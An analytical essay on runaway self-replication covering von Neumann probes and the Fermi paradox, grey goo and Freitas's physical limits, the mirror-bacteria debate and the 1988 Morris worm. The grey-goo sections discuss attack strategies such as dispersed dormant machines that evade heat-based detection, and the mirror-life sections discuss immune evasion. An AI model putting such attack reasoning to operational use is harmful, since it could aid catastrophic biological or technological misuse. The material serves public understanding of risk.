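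But a limit on copying seems fairly easy to add, and *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes a proposal for one. Putting one probe at each of 10^11 stars takes about 37 doublings, so a cap of 40 doublings would let the probes explore the whole Galaxy, and together they would weigh less than a thousandth of one asteroid belt. The danger that worried Sagan and Newman may explain why nobody has released an unlimited replicator, but it doesn't explain why no careful explorer has sent limited ones.

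The reply also requires nearly everyone to be prudent. If N civilisations could build an unlimited replicator, and each independently has a chance q of doing so, the chance that none does is

(1 − q)^N

If civilisations act independently, a chance of at least 50% that none of 1,000 has released replicators requires each one's chance of doing so to be below 0.07%. With a million civilisations, it has to be below one in 1.4 million. A single faction with a rocket could release them without the rest of its civilisation agreeing. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) repeats Michael Hart's point that a ban could hardly hold across many alien societies for billions of years. A Centauri Dreams reader observed that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, and that people had built 55,000 of them by the peak of the Cold War.

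The formula depends heavily on the assumption that civilisations make their decisions independently. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler (1982) divided his critics' objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of extraterrestrials. The sociological objections are weaker if there are many civilisations, because some civilisation will be an exception, whereas a technical obstacle would stop them all. Jones (2017), in *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox*, complains that discussions of these probes generally ignore how hard they would be to design, build and operate. If no self-sufficient factory can survive the voyage, we don't need to suppose that civilisations banned the probes to explain why we see none.

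A prudent civilisation might be able to police reckless ones if it arose first and its police spread quickly, but it would need von Neumann probes of its own, which the ban forbids. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arise at random over 5 billion years, or one every 5 million years on average. At Tipler's faster speed, police sent out by the first would cover the Galaxy in 4 million years, which is less than the average wait for a second civilisation. At his slower speed, about 60 others would arise before the police had finished.

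Such police would presumably be in the solar system too, and we might not know. A million-tonne station made of rock would be about 90 metres across, and astronomers have catalogued very few objects that small in the asteroid belt.

*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) judges that neither Sagan nor Tipler clearly won their debate. Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, that our position in the universe isn't special, and Tipler on Occam's razor, that we shouldn't assume more than the evidence requires. Both are sensible rules of thumb, but we can't use either to work out how many civilisations there are.

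### Deadly probes

In *The 'Great Silence'*, the physicist and novelist David Brin (1983) set out to list everything that might affect our chances of contact with other intelligent species. One item was "deadly probes", machines that seek out civilisations and destroy them. In a summary that a Centauri Dreams reader quotes, Brin explained that on this account we hear no radio traffic because everyone else was "killed shortly after discovering radio". The idea is now known as the Berserker hypothesis, after Saberhagen's machines.

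The hypothesis avoids the problem of universal prudence, because a single reckless or hostile civilisation is enough. It may not even need hostility, since in *Xenology* Brin imagines someone letting the machines loose by accident. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives a reason for releasing them on purpose, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two civilisations know nothing of each other's intentions and will meet only once. If the other is going to strike, it is better to strike first, and if it isn't, striking still removes a possible threat. Both therefore strike, although both would have preferred peace. (This leaves out retaliation by survivors.)

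The obvious objection is that a hunter of civilisations should have found us by now, but the strength of that objection depends on where the hunters are. Ellery argues that a civilisation following this strategy would have to explore its surroundings thoroughly, which suggests a machine in every system. A hunter in the Solar System would have detected our broadcasts within hours and had about a century to act. If the nearest hunter is instead d light years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light, our broadcasts would take d years to reach it, and it would take another 10d years to get here. After a century, only hunters within about nine light years could have arrived, and more distant ones might still be on their way.

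The survival of life on Earth is harder for the hypothesis to explain. The Earth has had oxygen in its atmosphere for more than two billion years, and a good telescope could have detected it from far away. A hunter meant to prevent rivals would find microbes much easier to kill than people with rockets. Saberhagen's Berserkers, which destroy all life, can't have come here, because life on Earth has never stopped. A hunter could still ignore living planets and wait for radio, but this version conveniently assumes the behaviour that would have spared us so far.

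Brin also offered a gentler explanation, quoted in Science Frontiers, that older species respect the potential of young worlds and keep quiet around them, like adults in a nursery. This has the same problem as Sagan and Newman's reply, because every expanding species would have to be equally considerate.

### Galaxies that look natural

We could also see a civilisation that had transformed another galaxy, even if it had left ours alone. A civilisation that uses a galaxy's starlight has to release the energy as heat, so the galaxy would look too dim in visible light and too bright at longer wavelengths. Astronomers call a civilisation that uses the power of a whole galaxy Type III, on a scale Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

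According to *Sunscreen* (2018), surveys have shown that fewer than one in 1,000 galaxies contain such civilisations. The Ĝ survey looked for heat from structures at roughly room temperature in about 100,000 galaxies, and found none in which such structures captured more than 85% of the starlight. Its limits were weaker for galaxies in which they captured only a quarter or half of the light.

Lacki doubted that collectors would be so warm. Most of a galaxy's light comes from stars much brighter than the Sun, and surrounding a red giant with solid habitats at a comfortable temperature could take as much material as the star itself contains. He suggested that builders could instead fill the galaxy with artificial dust made of tiny antennas. It would absorb the starlight and glow at barely more than the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, about 3 degrees above absolute zero. (The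 gain in efficiency would be modest. With starlight at 5,000 K, the theoretical maximum is 94% for a collector at 300 K and 99.9% for one at 3 K.)

Such a galaxy would look black through ordinary telescopes but emit bright microwaves. Lacki checked the catalogue of sources from the Planck satellite and found none with the right spectrum. That rules out shrouded galaxies otherwise like ours within about 2.3 billion light years, a region with about 3 million galaxies. He concluded that Type III societies are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe, and that we are alone, doomed, or very plausibly both.

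These results are strong evidence against replicators that keep using all the starlight they can get, but much weaker evidence against replicators that only consume material. The Sun's planets together have little more than a thousandth of its mass, so machines could consume every planet in a galaxy, run out of material for copies and go dormant, and the stars would shine as before. Hanson's 1998 model also predicts quiet regions behind a fast frontier. Light from the edge of Lacki's survey is about two billion years old, so someone could have transformed a galaxy there since the light left it.

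### Traces in the Solar System

Closer to home, Tipler expected visiting machines to have left the asteroid belt full of debris. Ellery disagrees, because he thinks the traces of mining by a self-replicating probe would be difficult to tell from natural processes. He considers the Moon a better place to look, since it would make an ideal manufacturing base. A probe could build simple nuclear reactors there from lunar materials, and their waste would have unusual proportions of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. He also suggests that a considerate probe might have buried a gift with asteroid material on the Moon, as payment for what it took, where only a technically advanced species could find and reach it. The obvious gift, he thinks, would be a machine that can build anything. (One might want to think carefully before switching it on.)

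Few people have looked for alien probes. Robert Freitas searched points near the Moon where a probe could easily hold its position, and found nothing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls searches for artefacts underdeveloped, and argues that the failure to find altered galaxies doesn't rule out a quiet expansion by machines. Freitas had similarly written in 1983 that observations could exclude only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology.

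The asteroid belt is good evidence that no pure replicator, meaning a machine that copies itself without limit, has operated in the Solar System for long. Even if each machine weighed 1,000 tonnes and took a million years to copy itself, a single one would have led to the whole belt being turned into copies within about 51 million years, and the belt is still there. Its survival doesn't rule out visits by explorer probes that cap their numbers, police probes that stay hidden or hunter probes that lie dormant. Tipler himself admitted that sufficiently advanced visitors could make themselves undetectable.

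### Expanders that have not arrived

The remaining possibility is that replicators or civilisations are spreading through the universe but haven't reached us yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and stop only when they meet one another. The model has three parameters: how quickly the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises with time, how common these civilisations are, and how fast they expand.

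The first number comes from the idea that evolution has to pass several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a technological species. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all in a time T is proportional to

T^n

Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as their middle estimate, partly from the timing of events in the Earth's history. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long then has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000, so nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future around small, long-lived stars. They argue that we are here so early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which nobody can arise in an empty region.

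Hanson and colleagues set the second number by treating the present date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to appear. They base the third on the fact that we see no regions altered by such civilisations. If the frontiers moved slowly, we should see enormous ones, so they infer that the frontiers move at more than half the speed of light. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

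The puzzle of our early arrival is the weakest part of the argument. Planets of small stars may be poor places for life because of flares, or because one side always faces the star. If hardly any of them can produce a technological species, we aren't especially early and need no deadline to explain our timing. Hanson and colleagues reply that life could take many routes, for instance on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter less. They also concede that the altered regions might look only subtly different. In that case we couldn't infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, but astronomers could search for the regions' faint circular borders.

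The model doesn't depend on why anyone expands. Carlsmith's locusts and music-loving civilisations would both count as grabby if they expanded at the same speed and changed what they passed.

### Why an empty sky is a poor witness

Observers like us arise only where replicators haven't yet arrived, so finding ourselves in such a place shows little about how many other places they have consumed. How much an empty sky tells us depends on how often observers in untouched places would see replicators coming.

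Suppose that an average of λ expansions have begun at places and times from which light could have reached us, and that their frontiers move at a fraction s of the speed of light. Light from an expansion that began t years ago has filled a sphere with a radius of t light years, while the settlers have filled one with a radius of st. A share s³ of the expansions whose light could be here would therefore have brought their settlers here too. If expansions start at random (and if we ignore the expansion of space), the chance that our region is untouched is e^(−λs³). Given that it is, the chance that we see nobody is

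e^(−λ(1 − s³))

The table uses λ = 3.

| Frontier speed | Chance that a region is untouched | Chance that observers in an untouched region see nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 99.7% | 5% |
| 50% | 69% | 7% |
| 90% | 11% | 44% |
| 99% | 5% | 91% |

At 99% of the speed of light, expansions have overrun nearly everywhere, yet most of the observers who remain see an empty sky.

Now compare three explanations, and give each the same probability before looking at the evidence:

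- Nobody ever built replicators, so the chance of silence is 100%.
- Somebody built them and something suppressed them, whether police, hunters or predatory mutants. Suppose there is a one in five chance that we would have noticed some trace by now, which makes the chance of silence 80%.
- They are expanding at 99% of the speed of light but are still distant, so the chance of silence is 91%.

Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of silence if it were true, then rescale the results to total 100%. The three explanations start at 33% each and end at 37%, 29% and 34%. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes Sagan's remark that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is nearly right here, because all three explanations predict that we would see very little. The remark fails when an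 explanation predicts something conspicuous. If the frontiers moved at half the speed of light, the third explanation would fall to 4%.

Some philosophers dispute the step that sets untouched regions apart, and would instead weight each explanation by how many observers it puts in our position. If all three explanations contain equally many young civilisations, fast expansion leaves only 5% of them with our view, and the probability of the third explanation falls to about 3%. But the same rule also favours a universe crowded with civilisations that never expand, rather than Tipler's nearly empty one. So whether silence counts against distant replicators depends partly on an unsettled question about probability that observation cannot answer.

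The absence of visible replicators is even weaker evidence about whether replicators would beat more sophisticated civilisations, because we see no such civilisations either. If civilisations had defeated every replicator in the Galaxy, it should still contain civilisations, and if they are too quiet for us to notice, some replicators could be too. The selection effect also means we can't take reassurance from the Earth having gone 4.5 billion years without being consumed, because anyone able to make that observation must live on a planet that has survived.

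Other evidence could distinguish between the explanations better than more years of silence. Finding one such machine on the Moon would show that somebody had built them. If astronomers found that small stars often have planets suitable for complex life, our early arrival would be harder to explain without a deadline set by expanding civilisations, and distant expanders would become more likely. The most direct evidence for such expanders would be a faint circular border across a field of galaxies. A frontier seen a billion light years away and moving at 99% of the speed of light would reach us about ten million years after its light.

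## Grey goo and its physical limits

Grey goo is the Earth-bound version of the same fear. Its machines would be the size of bacteria or smaller, and would consume the living matter of one planet instead of spreading between the stars. They might double in minutes and would have no interstellar distances to cross, so the contest could be over in months or less. But the defenders would already be on Earth, and the machines would have to get rid of their waste heat without burning the living matter they consume.

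### Drexler's warning and the controversy that followed

Eric Drexler introduced grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagined artificial "plants" crowding out real ones, and tough "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, blow about like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He worried that a simple laboratory accident might start it. The machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name to show that a replicator could wipe out all life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass, because outcompeting other life would not make it valuable.

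*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, brought the idea to a much wider public. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots differ from older weapons because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one bot can become many. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. In an interview with Casey Walker, he added that good intentions could lead to disaster as easily as bad ones.

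Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. The journalist John Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" because the computer industry was usually so optimistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be better than giving them up (Kurzweil 2000, *Promise and Peril*).

In Britain, the alarm peaked after the Prince of Wales raised questions about nanotechnology in 2003. A member of the Royal Society's working group on the subject recalled in Physics World that the prince's remarks led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo. Experts disagreed about whether such machines were possible. The astronomer Martin Rees thought that they broke no known physical law, according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*.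 The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants in a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Bacteria already copy themselves at roughly that size, so the doubt makes sense only for the tougher, less selective machines that Drexler described.

In their full report of July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering treated self-replicating machines as too far in the future to concern regulators, and concentrated on nanoparticles, which might harm people's health or the environment. The report's main proposals, described in The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004), included testing nanoparticles for safety as if they were new chemicals. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, suspected that industry had attacked the idea of grey goo for fear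 of a public backlash.

By then Drexler wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious matters, such as strategic competition between countries.

### How fast the machines could multiply

Soon after Joy's essay appeared, Freitas (2000) wrote *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which gave the first detailed estimate of how quickly grey goo could consume the biosphere.

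Living matter would be a good raw material for the machines because it supplies both carbon and energy. Life is about 23% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is only 0.03% carbon and contains very little usable energy. Natural radioactivity in rock would give a nanomachine less than a hundred-billionth of the power it needs. Grey goo would therefore threaten life on the surface much more than the planet underneath.

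Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would have two molecular arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms in all. It would weigh about as much as the smallest living cell. If each arm placed a million atoms per second, the pair could place them all in 35 seconds, and he allowed 100 seconds for a complete copy. One machine would weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, and the carbon in all living things weighs about 1.2 × 10^15 kg. To get from the first mass to the second takes

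log₂(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 109 doublings

At 100 seconds each, that is about three hours. Freitas gets 7,600 seconds, or about two hours, because he assumes that the parts of each machine start work before the whole machine is finished. The claim that grey goo could eat the biosphere in 10,000 seconds comes from rounding his figure up.

A single outbreak would take much longer to spread around the planet, about a month if the machines drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce this to 40 minutes. People would therefore have weeks longer to respond to a laboratory accident than to a planned attack.

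Shortages of particular elements could also slow the copying. Proposed molecular machines contain much more sulphur than living things do, and collecting it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. A lack of iron similarly limits plankton growth in the open ocean. A better design might need less sulphur, so this is a weaker safeguard than heat.

### The heat limit

Machines that take molecules apart and rebuild them give off heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of machinery built, roughly five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. If the machines' last doubling took only 100 seconds, the Earth's surface would have to reach more than 2,000 K to shed this heat as fast as they produced it. Diamond burns in air at about half that temperature, and the biomass they consume would burn at a much lower one.

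To find a more realistic speed, Freitas worked out how much extra heat the planet could radiate at a given temperature. The Earth absorbs about 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If the machines add P watts, the surface warms until

4πR²εσT⁴ = 1.75 × 10^17 + P

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. With ε at 0.97 and no machines, T is 281 K, or 8 °C. The real Earth is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat. If T rises by 4 degrees, the planet can shed about 10^16 watts more, roughly a thousand times the power people generated in 2000. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, rebuilding all 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter would release 5 × 10^23 joules. Shedding that heat at 10^16 watts would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

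The table gives Freitas's minimum time for the last doubling at different temperatures. The right-hand column uses a figure Drexler considered theoretically possible, although no known design comes close to it.

| Surface temperature | 100 megajoules per kilogram | 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
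| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The heat limit therefore protects people only from wasteful machines. Freitas expected early designs to be wasteful, partly because a machine that could digest every kind of living tissue would be very complicated.

Even for wasteful machines, 20 months may be an overestimate. Freitas applied the 100 megajoules per kilogram to the whole mass of life, but by his own figures, the carbon in living matter is only enough to build machines with about 23% of that mass. Building them would release about 1.2 × 10^23 joules, which the planet could shed in under five months at the same 4 degrees of warming. That is slightly more than all the chemical energy in living matter, so the machines would probably run out of fuel before they used all the carbon.

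If machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds kept the surface at 27 °C, they could double at full speed until they weighed about 5 × 10^10 kg, a hundred-thousandth of the mass of life. After that, the heat limit would make each doubling take about twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings would take seven months. Much slower machines could avoid noticeable warming, but they would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

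Solar-powered machines are an important exception, because they use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Freitas described a "gray dust" that floats in the air, takes its carbon from carbon dioxide and copies itself in about 46 minutes. If winds could spread it fast enough, the dust from one machine could block sunlight worldwide in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1% dimming only three and a half hours before that point, though very sensitive dust monitors might extend the warning to about 14 hours. Growth would then slow, because the machines would shade one another. Freitas proposed removing them with fine nets carried by robots that cannot copy themselves, but these robots would have to be built in advance.

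### Could the heat come too late?

Mailing-list readers quickly found problems with the idea that heat would reveal the machines. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, imagined an attacker who spends months scattering billions of dormant machines as dust. They all start copying together, so there is no single hot spot. Finney calculated that they would give off about 70 times as much power at the boiling point of water as at 4 degrees of warming. That increase takes six or seven doublings, or a little over ten minutes, though with less rounding it is about five doublings. By then, everything would be dead, even if the machines took weeks to finish eating.

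The Earth would eventually settle at these temperatures, but heating takes time. By Freitas's estimate of the heat that living matter can absorb, living matter would take about an hour to reach boiling point even if none of the heat escaped into the air. This delay would also make the warning late. If the machines doubled every 100 seconds, living matter would have warmed by less than a tenth of a degree when their power reached the level that would eventually cause 4 degrees of warming. Finney's conclusion therefore seems right, and temperature is a poor alarm against a widely dispersed attack.

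Another participant replied that infrared sensors could already detect very small hot spots. Freitas also proposed searching for the machines directly. Inspecting every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year would take 10^21 robots with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres. Finney objected that such a system would be among the most advanced imaginable uses of nanotechnology, so grey goo might come first. Joy, whose reply Freitas and Merkle quote, called a worldwide defence of this kind "outlandishly dangerous".

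McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested ways around the heat limit. The machines could digest their food in water at first, then switch to other methods as it got hotter. They could pump heat from the places where they were feeding to places they had already stripped. Most worryingly, they could turn only 10% of the living matter into copies and store the rest in a "stomach". This would still kill everything they consumed, and the destruction could spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. The limit would then depend on the energy needed to kill living things, which is probably much less than the energy needed to turn them into copies.

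McCluskey also doubted that early detection would be enough, since people often detect wildfires and invasions early but can't stop them. Freitas was more hopeful, because destroying a machine usually takes less effort than building one. If a defending robot needed 10 seconds to find and disable a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds, defenders with a tenth of the machines' total mass could stop the population from growing. But finding the machines might take much longer than 10 seconds, especially if an attacker had hidden them everywhere.

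### Manufacturing without free-living machines

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needs free-living replicators to make useful things. They proposed desktop factories in which molecular tools stay fixed in place and pass parts along. The tools could not move about, live on natural materials or mutate. Such a factory could still help make another, so production could grow exponentially without creating anything that could survive in the wild. Drexler concluded that this method was simpler and more efficient, so nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

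*Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes a list of what engineering grey goo would involve, drawn up by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research. Grey goo would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of plans and a computer to read them, break down whatever it met into simple ingredients, and build copies of itself from those ingredients. A tool in a desktop factory can do only the last of these, and it stops working if removed from the factory. The Center therefore saw no risk that molecular manufacturing would produce grey goo by accident.

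This is a good answer to Drexler's 1986 fear of an accident, but not to Joy's fear of misuse, because some people might want to build a runaway replicator. Freitas points out that a safe version of a technology doesn't prevent someone from making a dangerous one. The Center thought grey goo had almost no military or commercial value, but that a blackmailer might use it or a hobbyist might release it for the challenge.

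Skilled programmers write computer viruses and publish the code, then people with much less skill release them. The difficulty of building grey goo would similarly protect people only until someone published a working design. If many hobbyists then released modified versions, they would supply the variation that a fixed-design replicator lacks, and a defence that worked against one version might fail against the next.

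Freitas wanted to ban machines that forage and copy themselves in the wild, but allow safer kinds of molecular manufacturing under regulation. He opposed a ban on the whole field because he expected responsible groups to obey it and stop developing defences while others carried on. Phoenix and Drexler also favoured prohibiting dangerous replicators, but they worried more about other weapons that molecular manufacturing could produce, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

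The debate seems to have changed little since then. No major study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have revised Freitas's limits, and nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler that could test them. The most reasonable view is still that grey goo is physically conceivable but a long way off, and that someone would probably have to build it deliberately.

### Why bacteria haven't eaten the Earth

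Bacteria are self-replicating machines, and the fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If a bacterium weighing 10^-15 kg and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the rest of life on Earth after about 34 hours. No population of bacteria has done this in more than three billion years.

Bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste, and are killed by viruses and other microbes. Each kind can also digest only certain materials, within a limited range of temperature and acidity. A bacterium that could eat everything would seem to have an enormous advantage, so its absence suggests that versatility has drawbacks. The equipment for digesting wood, oil and flesh takes energy to make and carry, and a specialist can often grow faster on any one of them. A self-replicating machine that could consume any material would need a similar range of tools.

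Living things also provide some support for the heat limit. After billions of years of selection for efficiency, plants and microbes still use about 38 megajoules of energy for each kilogram of carbon they take in, so Freitas doubted that early nanomachines would do much better.

Evolution has not produced every possible design. It works through small changes to existing organisms, and every intermediate form has to survive, so it may never have been able to produce machines made of diamond. Such machines might also escape the viruses and digestive enzymes that limit bacteria, since these evolved alongside the things they attack and probably could not break down diamond. Biologists have a related worry about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. The history of bacteria is therefore good evidence about limits that apply to any chemistry, such as heat and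 scarce elements, but weak evidence about whether anything would eat the machines.

Ancient bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other microbes. This took a very long time, but it shows that replicators can change a whole planet.

If versatility takes as many resources in machines as it seems to in bacteria, the first dangerous machines might consume only one kind of material. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from machines that consumed tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt. Both are uniform and rich in energy, and traffic would carry the machines from road to road. The world's asphalt weighs less than 1% as much as its living matter, so losing it would be disastrous for transport but would not end life, and regular inspection and cleaning might be enough to prevent the loss.

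## Mirror bacteria, self-copying software and robot factories compared

Machines that eat asphalt may never exist, but people now worry about three other kinds of runaway copying. Biologists have warned against building bacteria from mirror-image molecules, a British government institute tests whether AI systems can copy themselves, and economists estimate how fast factories could multiply if robots built them. So far only software has spread beyond its author's control, as a self-copying program did in 1988.

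### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. It should grow just like its ordinary counterpart if it had food it could use. But enzymes, viruses and immune cells recognise molecules largely by shape, and reversed molecules fit them poorly.

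Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might manage it in the next 10 to 30 years. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse the handedness of a cell's molecules all at once. The three billion years in which bacteria have failed to overrun the Earth therefore didn't test whether mirror bacteria could.

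In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the dangers of mirror bacteria. Several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria, and most had doubted that the danger was serious. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argues that mirror bacteria could find enough food in many places, since some nutrients have no handedness. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

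Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. But immune cells must cut up a bacterium's proteins before the body can make most kinds of antibody, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside many different animals without being adapted to any of them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

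Adamala and colleagues expected countermeasures to protect only a few people and places. Chemists could make mirror antibiotics, but nobody could spread them through the world's soils and seas, where the bacteria would keep evolving. Designers could make the bacteria dependent on a substance found only in laboratories, but evolution, accident or sabotage might defeat that safeguard. The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, but wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

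### What the critics replied

Zhu (2025), a biologist who works on mirror molecules, thinks the danger is too distant to justify restricting basic research. His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, while a living cell contains hundreds or thousands of kinds of component, many of them still uncharacterised. Researchers can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu proposes treating the first such cell as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make and governments would still have time to act. This plan is reasonable if the gap between the two is long, but nobody knows whether it will be.

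He also questions how well mirror bacteria could hide from the immune system. Their surfaces would carry complex sugars, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins, so the body might recognise some of them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* adds that some ordinary bacteria have mirror-form amino acids in their outer coats, which can provoke antibodies. The immune system would therefore have some defences, although probably not its strongest ones.

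Researchers also disagree about whether mirror bacteria could spread in the wild at all. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, modelled competition between natural and mirror microbes and found that a shortage of usable nutrients would severely limit the mirror microbes. Six researchers, five of whom had signed the *Science* warning, replied in July 2026 with *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the result depends on what kills the bacteria.

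A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond have multiplied until births balance deaths. Hazards that would affect both kinds equally, such as currents that carry cells away, kill them at a rate D. Viruses, predators and the toxins of other microbes kill them at a rate P, so they must be multiplying at a rate D + P. Now add a few mirror bacteria that escape everything in P but, with less to eat, multiply at only a fraction f of the ordinary rate. They increase if

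f(D + P) > D, which means f > D/(D + P)

If viruses and predators cause no deaths (P = 0), the mirror bacteria would have to outgrow the natural ones, which they can't do on less food. If viruses and predators cause half of all deaths, the mirror bacteria need to grow only a little more than half as fast as the natural ones. At 80% of deaths, they need to grow only a little more than a fifth as fast.

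Pla-Mauri and colleagues do include a predator in one model, and the mirror bacteria can then invade, but they treat this as a special case that applies mainly to degraded ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues answer that deaths from predation are normal in surface waters, rich soils and living hosts. Their argument seems stronger, since the models on both sides show the same effect of predators. The critics' case is strongest in places with little food and few predators.

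Researchers can estimate f without making a mirror bacterium. As *Microbial Primer* explains, feeding mirror nutrients to ordinary bacteria poses the same problem as feeding ordinary nutrients to mirror bacteria. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* used the same symmetry to test mirror versions of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria. They had little or no effect, which suggests that the original drugs would do little against mirror bacteria. Pieces of mirror protein did provoke antibodies when the researchers attached them to a carrier protein and added an ingredient that stimulates the immune system, so a vaccine might be possible for people, though it would not protect forests.

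### What institutions have done

As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The scientists behind the warning now believe nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they won't pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

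The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. Even so, Ireland saw no sign of a binding moratorium in February 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* still called for global rules and for companies to screen synthetic DNA orders.

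The hardest disagreement is about where research should stop. Attendees at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) thought mirror molecules offered large benefits and few risks. But some tools for producing those molecules in quantity would also bring a mirror cell closer. Zhu wants to develop one such tool because it could speed up drug discovery. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody made it, though he could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell.

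### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It carried no payload and destroyed no files. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court that upheld his conviction found that he had wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and had tried to keep the program from attracting attention.

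Morris had foreseen the danger of too many copies. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy and normally left if it found one. But a suspicious administrator could fake a positive result, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the check came back positive. He expected people to clear out the surplus copies unknowingly by restarting their machines every week or two.

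His mistake was to underestimate how often the worm would ask. Suppose that every vulnerable computer already has the worm and that each copy contacts one computer an hour. A computer with m copies also receives about m contacts an hour, since every other computer is sending out as many. It accepts one in seven, and so gains m/7 copies an hour. The more copies there are, the faster new ones arrive, and the doubling time is

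7 ln 2 ≈ 4.9 hours

In the week before a restart, there would be time for about 35 doublings. The one-in-seven rule therefore slowed the exponential growth but could not stop it, and real computers ground to a halt after far fewer copies. (The contact rate is invented, and a faster one would shorten the doubling time in proportion.)

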